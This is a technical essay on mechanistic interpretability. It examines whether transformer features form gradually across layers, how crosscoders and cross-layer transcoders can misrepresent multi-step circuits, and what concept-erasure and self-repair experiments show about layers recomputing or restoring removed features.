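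In a later paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that editing a single layer did have some effect, but a weaker one. They attribute the difference to earlier tokens, which still held information about the original board that later layers could use. They think editing every token at a single layer might therefore work well too. But the edit would probably have to change more than the disc's colour, because later layers could work out the original colour again if the list of moves remained readable in the stream.

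*MetaOthello* (2026) offers some support for the idea that editing one layer can be enough if the edit changes everything relevant. It describes models trained on several variants of Othello, including one that uses different tokens for the moves. A single rotation of the activations converts the representation of classic Othello into that of this variant. Applying the rotation at any one of layers 1 to 7 made the model predict the variant's moves nearly as well as it normally does. At layer 8, just before the output, the rotation worked for the first prediction but less and less well as the game went on. By that layer, the model had already computed its moves for classic Othello, and one rotation could no longer correct them.

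Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to edit the board, which was to add the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the stream at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. These edits show that the model uses the directions, but not that each layer needs its own edit, because a larger addition at one layer might have had the same effect.

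The model also has ways to find legal moves other than using the board state. Towards the end of a game, it often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules at that point, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. Their edits still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model was using the board state as well.

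The Othello experiments suggest that several layers write the same variable and several layers read it, and that later layers still add information after an edit at a single layer. They don't show whether these later writes are a fixed part of the normal computation or a response to the edit.

### Beliefs that no single layer contains

In the Othello models, a probe can read nearly the whole board from one late layer. But in 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found information that was linearly readable only from several layers together. They trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues tested whether a linear map could recover these probabilities, called belief states, from the residual stream.

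For one process, the last layer's residual stream was enough for the map. Another process repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. For this process, the map needed the residual streams of all layers at once.

This is probably because different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Suppose an observer knows it has just seen the first bit of a group of three. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. The model's last layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop this distinction even though earlier layers represented it.

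The pieces can end up at different layers. For example, if layer 1 writes a quantity p along some direction and layer 2 writes q − p along the same direction, the stream contains p after layer 1 and q after layer 2, but neither layer contains both. A linear map that receives both streams can recover p and q because it can, in effect, weight each layer's write separately, whereas the final stream contains only the sum of the writes.

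No block in an ordinary transformer receives the residual stream at its own position from all layers at once. But attention heads at later tokens can read p at one layer and q at another, so the model could still use the whole belief state piece by piece. If it does, editing one layer would change only some of the pieces.

However, the linear map does not show that the model uses them or how the layers depend on one another. In the example, layer 2 could read p from the stream and subtract it, or compute q − p directly from the tokens. Editing p would distinguish these cases, because the stream would still end at q if layer 2 reads p and adjusts its write, but would otherwise be off by the size of the edit.

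### How common is gradual formation?

Athletes, board games and random bits are narrow cases. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, looked for gradual formation more broadly, in 35 models and for seven concepts such as negation, sentiment and causation. At each layer, Henry measured how well the activations separated texts with and without the concept:

separation = distance between the two groups' averages / typical spread within a group

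The separation often had more than one peak. On average, Henry's method divided a model's layers into 2.2 regions per concept, each around its own peak. When there were two peaks, the directions at the shallow and deep peaks had an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. These directions could represent two features that both separate the same texts, or one feature whose direction drifts across layers.

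These regions are weaker evidence of gradual formation than they may seem. The method assigns every layer to some region, so a region's length does not measure how many layers helped form the concept. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the region for causation covers all 48 layers. Separation could also rise because the spread within the groups shrinks, without any layer adding to the concept.

Henry had made seven predictions in advance. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, counted one as supported and one as partially supported. The corrected version from August confirms none of them:

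- Three predictions are not supported, including the one that had been partially supported.
- One is untestable as stated, because it assumed a single peak.
- The other three remain unresolved. They include the only one that the first version counted as supported, which said that concepts in different models match best at corresponding depths.

A companion study with more concepts rates three of the seven as partially supported.

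One of Henry's failed predictions was that removing a concept's direction would work best in the middle of its region, while the model was still forming the concept. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the direction persisted after the concept had formed, and removing it worked about equally well at any of the later layers, as we would expect of a carried feature. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma.

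But Henry mostly measured success by how much the removal reduced the separation. Part of that reduction follows from removing the direction that defines the separation, so only the part that lasts to the final layer is informative. In a small test of the models' predictions, removing a concept at its peak had no more effect than removing it at a comparable layer away from the peak.

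## Does a feature that spans layers in a dictionary span them in the model?

Henry had to choose the seven concepts in advance, whereas crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can find features that span layers without any labels. These features may not match the model's own structure, because training rewards the dictionaries only for predicting the model's activations with few active features. A single dictionary feature can help predict the activations from something the model carries along the residual stream, something several layers build, or even a series of different steps.

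### What the training rewards

A crosscoder has two sets of weights for each feature. Its encoder vectors r₁ … rₙ read the model's activations x₁ … xₙ at n layers, and its decoder vectors d₁ … dₙ help rebuild them. The feature's strength on one token is

f = ReLU(r₁·x₁ + r₂·x₂ + … + rₙ·xₙ + constant)

and it adds f·dₖ to the reconstruction of layer k. Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders to minimise

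squared reconstruction error at all layers + λ × sum over features of f × (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖dₙ‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose "French" has strength 1 and adds a vector of length 1 to the stream at each of five layers. The penalty is 5 whether the dictionary uses five separate features, one per layer, or a single feature with five decoder vectors, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages merging. Merging helps because a dictionary has a limited number of features, and replacing five with one frees four for something else. For the same total number of features, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which they take as evidence that the layers contain a lot of redundant information. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

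They could have treated all the decoder vectors as one long vector and penalised its length, √(‖d₁‖² + … + ‖dₙ‖²). The merged "French" feature would then cost √5, or about 2.2, instead of 5, so the penalty would directly reward merging. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, whose features rebuild MLP outputs at their own layer and later ones, use this version. Their training minimises

squared error in all MLP outputs + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × f × length of the long decoder vector)

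where c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making its decoder longer therefore adds little to the penalty, which comes close to simply counting active features.

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream merges copies of a feature across layers, even if later layers only carried it, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges repeated writes. A CLT feature with long decoder vectors at seven layers is therefore evidence that seven MLPs wrote something related to it, but a crosscoder feature that spans seven layers is not.

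### Features that peak and fade

Lindsey and colleagues used their crosscoder for an 18-layer model to study how far features extend and how their directions drift. They plotted the decoder vector lengths of 50 randomly chosen features at each layer. Most features peaked at one layer and were weaker before and after it. The decline was sometimes abrupt but often gradual, and many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or even all layers. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar range in their CLTs, from features that mainly help rebuild one or a few MLP outputs to features with strong outputs all the way to the last layer.

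Features also showed no natural limit on how many layers they spanned. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss fell fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. If most features had spanned about five layers, for example, the loss should have fallen more slowly beyond that width.

A gradual change in the length of a feature's decoder vectors across layers is weak evidence that the model computes the feature gradually. The decline after the peak could appear even if the model only carries the feature forward unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that all layers counted about equally. If the residual stream doubled in length over ten layers, a feature with a constant raw value would therefore have decoder vectors half as long at the end as at the start.

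In layers before the peak, a feature's decoder vectors may represent the feature's causes. This crosscoder reads all layers at once, so it can detect from layer 8 that a text is in French and use the feature's strength to help rebuild layer 2. The stream at layer 2 may contain only the individual French words, but the decoder vector there would still be useful because those words are more likely when the text is in French. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a version that prevents this, because each feature reads one layer and rebuilds only that layer and later ones. That version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well.

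Lindsey and colleagues caution that even a feature that really grows from layer to layer could result from either amplification or parallel build-up. In the linear model, the amplified feature had values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Layers that independently write 1, 1, 2 and 4 produce the same running totals, so a crosscoder would assign both features the same profile. Removing the feature after layer 2 leaves a final value of 0 under amplification and 6 under parallel build-up.

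Barez and colleagues write that crosscoders help distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. The decoder vectors show whether a feature's direction or length changes, but not whether the layer that changed it had read the feature.

### Which layers does a crosscoder feature depend on?

The lengths of the decoder vectors describe where a crosscoder writes its reconstruction. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also measured which layers each feature's strength depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of four language models and calculated two quantities for each feature. The first uses the decoder vectors:

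norm coherence = (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d₈‖) / the largest of these lengths

For the second, they replaced one layer's activations with zeros in the crosscoder's input and recorded how much the feature's strength changed. If f is the normal strength and f₋ₖ the strength without layer k, then

Sₖ = average over tokens of |f − f₋ₖ| / f

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / the largest of these S values

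A tiny constant added to f prevents division by zero. Both measures range from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers contribute equally. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, because each feature effectively depends on one or two layers.

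They replaced the crosscoder's independent weights for each layer with a low-rank factorisation, which builds the weights of all features at all layers from a smaller set of shared components. They also hid each layer's activations from the encoder with 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. Neither change raised functional coherence on its own, but the two together roughly doubled it to about 4. Their explanation is that masking pushes the encoder to read more layers, and the shared components let a feature extend to layers it did not use before.

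Features with high functional coherence often had recognisable meanings, such as US states and cities (6.9) or verbs of advocacy (7.1). The lowest-scoring features included one for digits and one for closing brackets, both at 1.0. A language model judged that 405 features in the standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had a clear meaning, compared with 3,319 in the modified one.

The modified crosscoder finds more meaningful features, but functional coherence is a poor measure of whether a feature spans layers in the model. For example, if the model carries a "French" feature with a value of 8 through all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it in many ways.

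| Layers the encoder reads | Strength | Loss of strength if one of these layers is hidden | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 only | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| Layers 4 and 5 equally | 8 | 50% | 2 |
| All eight equally | 8 | 12.5% | 8 |

The model's computation is identical in all three rows. Because each layer contains the whole feature, one layer is enough to read it, and the standard training objective does not reward reading more. This may be the case for the digit feature, since a token's embedding already determines whether the token is a digit and later layers only have to carry that information. The feature's norm coherence of 5.8 suggests that it is present at many of the eight layers, even though the crosscoder reads it from one.

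A high score does not show joint computation either. Masking favours features that the crosscoder can recover when a layer is missing, and a carried feature is easy to recover because every other layer has a copy. A feature that eight layers build in parallel could have a score of 1, because its full value is in the stream after the last of them and the crosscoder could read it there.

High functional coherence would be more informative if no single layer contained the feature, as with the belief states that Shai and colleagues could recover only from all layers together. But the score does not distinguish this case from eight redundant copies of the feature. Hiding a layer from the crosscoder leaves the language model unchanged, so the later activations still contain everything the hidden layer contributed.

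Features with higher functional coherence scores were not always better. Demou and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the best single feature classified texts in six tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 51.2% for the standard crosscoder, 64.8% for separate SAEs, 73.0% for the factorised crosscoder with masking and 81.9% for the factorised crosscoder without it. In Pythia-410M, where they plotted the coherence scores, the version without masking also classified better than the masked one, although its functional coherence was only about 2. Factorisation seems to have improved the features, while masking mainly changed how many layers they read.

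### A two-step circuit described as two one-step circuits

A CLT can go wrong in a more serious way, by leaving out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, another ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a small network with hand-set weights. The network calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP has four neurons:

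e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b false, e is 1. If b is true and a false, f is 1. Otherwise both are 0, so e + f is a XOR b, and g + h is likewise c XOR d. The second MLP has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The network has two steps, because the second neuron reads only what the first four have written.

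A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features produced the second MLP's output directly from a, b, c and d. The CLT replaced a circuit from inputs to XORs to answer with two separate circuits, one from inputs to XORs and one from inputs to answer. A per-layer transcoder, whose features each rebuild only the MLP output at their own layer, found the second step, from XORs to answer.

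One step is enough for the answer because the network has so few possible inputs. Four features can each recognise one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first term is 4 − 3 = 1 and the others are 0. The trained CLT used a similar lookup table with eight features. Four detected the true cases, and the other four each detected that one of the XORs was false.

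*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that transcoders usually have less freedom to depart from a model's mechanism because they replace the model one step at a time, and each step has to give the right result. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every operation. The CLT in the XOR example also matches the network's state after every MLP. But matching both states does not require computing the second from the first, and the CLT computes the second from the original inputs instead.

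### Why an extra decoder vector is nearly free

The CLT has to activate some first-layer features anyway to reproduce the first MLP's output. Giving one of them a second decoder vector is penalised less than activating another feature in the second layer. If the training only limits the number of active features, the extra decoder vector doesn't count towards that limit. If it penalises the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, the penalty for N decoder vectors of equal length is √N times the penalty for one, compared with N times for N separate features.

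The table compares the sparsity penalties of three descriptions of the XOR network, each of which reproduces both MLPs exactly. The first copies the original neurons. The other two have one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs with at least one true XOR, and that feature writes the correct values of e, f, g and h. In the second description, a second-layer feature then computes i. In the third, the first-layer features also write i. All active features have strength 1, and the penalties are averages over the 16 inputs, before any tanh is applied.

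| Description | Number of active features | Length of the long decoder vector | Sum of decoder lengths per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two steps | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table, then a second step | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lookup table that writes both layers | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

The first two penalties are lowest for the description without a second step. That description loses its advantage over the other lookup table if the decoder lengths are added up separately for each layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. The researchers who gave the XOR example suggested this change but had not tested it. A commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

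The last column also shows that this change would not bring back the original circuit, because both lookup tables still have a lower loss. A per-layer transcoder can make this kind of mistake too. Olah trained transcoders on a network that only computes absolute values, but repeated one input many times in the training data. A transcoder trained on this data developed a feature for the repeated input, although the network did not treat that input differently from any other. The feature appeared only when the input was repeated and the transcoder was also under pressure to be sparse.

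Olah proposes matching the network's Jacobian, which describes how small changes in a layer's input affect its output. In the absolute-value example, this largely removed the memorised feature. Matching the Jacobian should also expose the missing step in the XOR network. When both XORs are true, a small change in e changes the second MLP's output, but the CLT's version of that output does not depend on e. Olah tested the remedy only on the absolute-value example and doubts that an exact match is desirable in a model with superposition.

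Lookup tables are less realistic for language models, which have too many possible inputs to list. The incentive to extend early features to later layers remains, but using the true intermediate steps may often be the most efficient way to get accurate predictions.

### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out a possible case. They use dictionaries to draw graphs of which features influence which others on the way to a prediction. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, and a trace is less likely to break off because one feature in the chain is missing. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each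 other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

The paper with the XOR example looked for signs of a general bias by comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders, both trained on GPT-2 small with matched settings. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so GPT-2's activations alone don't explain the difference in the CLT.

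Researchers drew graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B and calculated what share of the total contribution came from features at each depth. With per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly evenly from layer to layer. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but successful merging would also produce them. Suppose ten MLPs build a feature in parallel from the words. The CLT should represent it with one early feature that has ten decoder vectors, and the graph would then attribute all ten contributions to the early layer. The Gemma comparison is also weaker because different teams trained the two kinds of dictionary. Researchers could now use Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* release, which includes both CLTs and per-layer transcoders for the same model.

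The most specific evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT License and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders suggest that two groups of features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of this kind and on none of 20 control texts. Steering against this group changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

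The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb group in the CLT, which connects the prediction mainly to features in the first two layers. The CLT graph therefore looks like pure memorisation, while the per-layer transcoder graph looks like general grammar with some memorisation added. The steering result is good evidence that Gemma has a direction for verb forms that affects its output, but weaker evidence that Gemma needs this direction to predict "sell", because adding or subtracting a feature can change an output that the model normally produces in another way. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

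Ameisen and colleagues' own tests do not clearly favour per-layer transcoders. They changed the activations in an 18-layer model and in the version they built from a dictionary, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the cross-layer transcoder version had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the model, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster.

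### Can matching outputs reveal a skipped step?

Researchers often evaluate these dictionaries by replacing the model's MLPs with them. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly in this role, although they divide the computation differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison between three tests, in which the dictionary reads the original activations, reads activations that contain its own earlier errors, or replaces only one MLP at a time. If the dictionary copied each MLP's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results.

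The CLT in the XOR example would pass all three. It makes no errors on the 16 inputs, so there are none to pass on. It would also do well on replacement and completeness scores, which measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features instead of unexplained error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a new kind of CLT had the highest scores of four designs on 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base. This is evidence that the new CLT leaves less of the model's activity unexplained, but a graph can score high and still lack an intermediate step.

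Commenters on the XOR work questioned whether a missing step matters if the outputs are right. One argued that a single-layer CLT could be faithful in this task, since one MLP can compute the whole expression. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the real circuit has two steps and that a CLT is supposed to explain how the model solved the task. Another objection was that the licence example might only show one missing feature. Lange answered that the training objective encourages such omissions and that the team was working on more examples.

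A third commenter suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, because faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions about new situations. The four-term formula fails such a test. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and therefore i = 1, but the formula gives 0. Lange thought the test worthwhile but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answers for all numbers.

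Two circuits that agree on every text can still predict different effects for an edit at one layer, because the edit creates a combination of activations that may not occur on any ordinary input. Suppose e and g are both 1, and we remove e after the first MLP. The original network's answer changes from 1 to 0, because the second neuron now receives only g. The CLT predicts that the answer will stay at 1, because it describes the two MLPs as working in parallel and the answer as coming directly from the inputs.

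*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a CLT's explanation applies first of all to the CLT, and to the original model only if the CLT is faithful. Testing the CLT's predictions in the original model is a partly independent check. The test has to break the connection between the layers to tell a merged feature from a skipped step, as Google DeepMind's team did with the MLPs that recall an athlete's sport. A feature that spans ten layers in a dictionary is good evidence that the activity it predicts at those layers varies together on ordinary text, but only a change to the model can show whether the later activity would have occurred without the earlier activity.

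## What is left after a feature is removed at one layer?

Part of a feature's effect can survive removal at one layer because later layers write the feature again, either independently or in response to the removal. It can also survive because earlier layers had already read the feature, copies remain at other tokens, or the edit missed part of the feature at the edited layer. Experiments that remove something at one layer and measure the effect at later layers can rule out some of these explanations, but they rarely narrow them to one.

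### Part of speech in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT's later layers recover a word's part of speech after it was removed from an earlier layer. They used INLP, which trains a linear probe to read the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this until new linear probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common class. They applied INLP at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on each of them.

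When the word was visible in the input, most of the information came back after an early removal. Removing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removals at deeper layers. Late removals also reduced word prediction accuracy the most. At layer 11, removing part of speech lowered it by 41 points more than removing the same number of random directions.

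Most likely, later layers write the property independently, whether or not it was removed earlier. INLP leaves much of the information about which word is present, and a layer that can identify the word "table" can compute again that it is a noun. But the probes measure only how readable the property is at a later layer. To rule out that later layers are restoring the property in response to its removal, we would need to know whether they write the same thing when nothing has been removed.

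The trend reversed for hidden words, which BERT has to predict from their context. After part-of-speech information was removed at layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class. BERT can't work out a hidden word's part of speech from the word itself. The part of speech was also hard to read at these early layers, so the removal probably interrupted a multi-step computation by taking away clues that later layers would have combined. Alternatively, INLP may have damaged unrelated information, since it can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions.

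### A smaller removal, and what it misses

Belrose and colleagues (2023) reduced this damage in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector, so their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. The averages of 18 part-of-speech classes differ along at most 17 directions, so LEACE removes 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the classes partly readable.

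Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at one BERT layer at a time, with the words visible, and got different results from two erasure methods. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. The recovery that Elazar and colleagues found suggests another reading, in which early removals do little harm because many layers remain that can recompute part of speech. The LEACE experiment did not probe those later layers, so its results don't show whether the model recovered part of speech or did not use it.

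Whether erasing a feature helps or hurts can also depend on the layer. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from BERT, one layer at a time, and tested the model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at the deep layers raised accuracy slightly on average. The paper attributes this to negation adding misleading similarities between sentences at some layers.

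Even a perfect linear removal can leave a feature for later layers to recover. Suppose the value v along some direction is 0 for verbs and either −2 or 2, equally often, for nouns. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove and no linear probe can separate the classes. But an MLP can compute ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), which is 0 for verbs and 2 for nouns, and write the result along a new direction. A linear probe after that MLP would detect part of speech again, although the information never left the stream.

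*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces a method to remove such remnants. It trains a nonlinear probe, moves each vector slightly in a direction that weakens the probe's prediction, and keeps the change close to how natural vectors vary nearby. It trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. The strongest version first applies LEACE, then removes the main difference in how the two classes spread around their averages. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, adding MANCE to earlier erasure methods consistently left less of the concept readable, so those methods had missed part of the representation at the edited layer. These tests do not show whether later layers would have used what was left.

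### Why concept scrubbing erases at every layer

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of a network, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at layer 1 changes the vectors that reach layer 2, so an eraser fitted to layer 2 of the unedited network might no longer remove the whole concept. Scrubbing therefore goes through the layers in order and fits each eraser to vectors computed with the earlier erasers already applied.

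In one study, researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For comparison, they also reported the error after removing random directions and the error of a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
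| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on the information that scrubbing removes, but scrubbing probably removes more than part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicts worse than a model that uses only word frequencies, and losing only part-of-speech information should not make it that bad. The erasure method also matters. An older method called SAL raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, almost twice the error with LEACE.

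These results do not show that later layers write part of speech back. In these models, the erasers acted on each block's input just after normalisation. If that changes only the copy the block reads, the residual stream keeps the feature, and the next block can read it even if no layer has written it again. Scrubbing would then be necessary even for a purely carried feature. Comparing scrubbing with a single removal from the residual stream would show how much later writes contribute.

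### How much of self-repair restores anything?

Other experiments remove the output of one component, such as an attention head, instead of a direction in the stream. The feature studied is usually support for a particular next word, measured by the word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). If a component directly adds 1.0 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, researchers say the network has repaired itself.

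McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers partly compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual to the logit of the model's preferred word. Several late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the model, these two responses together made up for about 70% of its lost contribution.

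The two responses mean very different things for the feature. The table shows a component that adds 1.0 to a logit, followed by one of three later components.

| Later component | Adds normally | Adds after removal | Normal total | Total after removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fills in when needed | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Suppresses 70% of the signal | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

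Comparing the loss with the removed 1.0 correctly excludes the independent write, which would have happened anyway. But it gives the same figure for a restoring write and for released suppression. Releasing suppression doesn't bring back any of the feature, and the loss is small only because suppression had already cancelled most of the original contribution.

By this standard, much of the Hydra effect is not restoration. Compensation was most predictable after removals at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation in later layers' changes. Nearly all of that compensation came from MLPs that suppressed less. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the removal was at an earlier layer. McGrath and colleagues measured only effects on the logit, so their results don't show whether the attention layers whose effects grew also restore features that other layers read.

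### Repair without any repairing component

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single attention heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied widely, even for the same head. Later changes could make up for almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

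Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair although no attention or MLP block comes after them. Only the final normalisation could be responsible, because removing a head's output usually shortens the stream and so slightly enlarges everything else. If S is the normal scaling factor and S′ the factor after the removal, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

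Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution, although no component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough guide because the ratios are very noisy. Replacing the head's output with zeros can disturb the scale more than replacing it with a typical output.

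In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements, renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of the removed contribution and the other a share of the compensation. Changing one or two neurons may also alter the stream's length less than replacing a whole head does.

### Heads that fill in, and heads that stop suppressing

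The clearest evidence for writes that restore a removed feature comes from a task where the model reads about Mary and John, then has to name Mary as the person John gives something to. Some attention heads normally copy her name to the end of the sentence. Others, known as backup heads, mostly do this only when researchers disable the first group. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads start copying names when they are given the residual stream from the earlier point where the usual heads read it. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, but that the usual heads' output normally suppresses the backup heads.

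However, many apparent backups may be suppressors. Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads that their edit could affect in the same task in GPT-2 small. Seven responded linearly to the strength of the signal, all with a negative slope, which again suggests a standing response. But the slope alone doesn't show whether a component is releasing suppression or making a restoring write. The difference is whether its contribution ends near zero (released suppression) or becomes positive (a restoring write) once the signal is gone.

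Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair in this task exactly among its sources. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name and measured how the contributions of all other components changed, which excludes anything those components would have written anyway. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

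If those other components include suppressors that the researchers did not identify, the 0.51 is only an upper limit on their net restoration. An MLP whose contribution goes from −0.5 to −0.2 adds 0.3 to this figure without supporting the correct name. McGrath and colleagues' results for late MLPs make this a serious possibility.

Repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the full loss. The largest, with 12 billion, was still missing about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. Released suppression offset 73% of the missing contribution in the small model but only a little over 10% in the large one, which had much less suppression to release. Studies of small models may therefore overestimate how much larger models repair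 themselves.

### Layers that correct the previous layer

Suppression can also act on much more than one word's logit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the total writes of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, a layer's write usually pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

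They then scaled a layer's write in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer opposed a larger write more strongly, and the similarity changed almost linearly. When they removed the write completely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing write, especially in early layers. If removing the write only released suppression, the opposition would disappear, but this positive alignment would not appear.

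The result resembles the linear model's restored case, where a constant contribution becomes visible once a negative response stops cancelling it. But similarity between two whole vectors does not show which features returned. The layers' writes could also point the same way just because they share a general direction that has little to do with the particular text.

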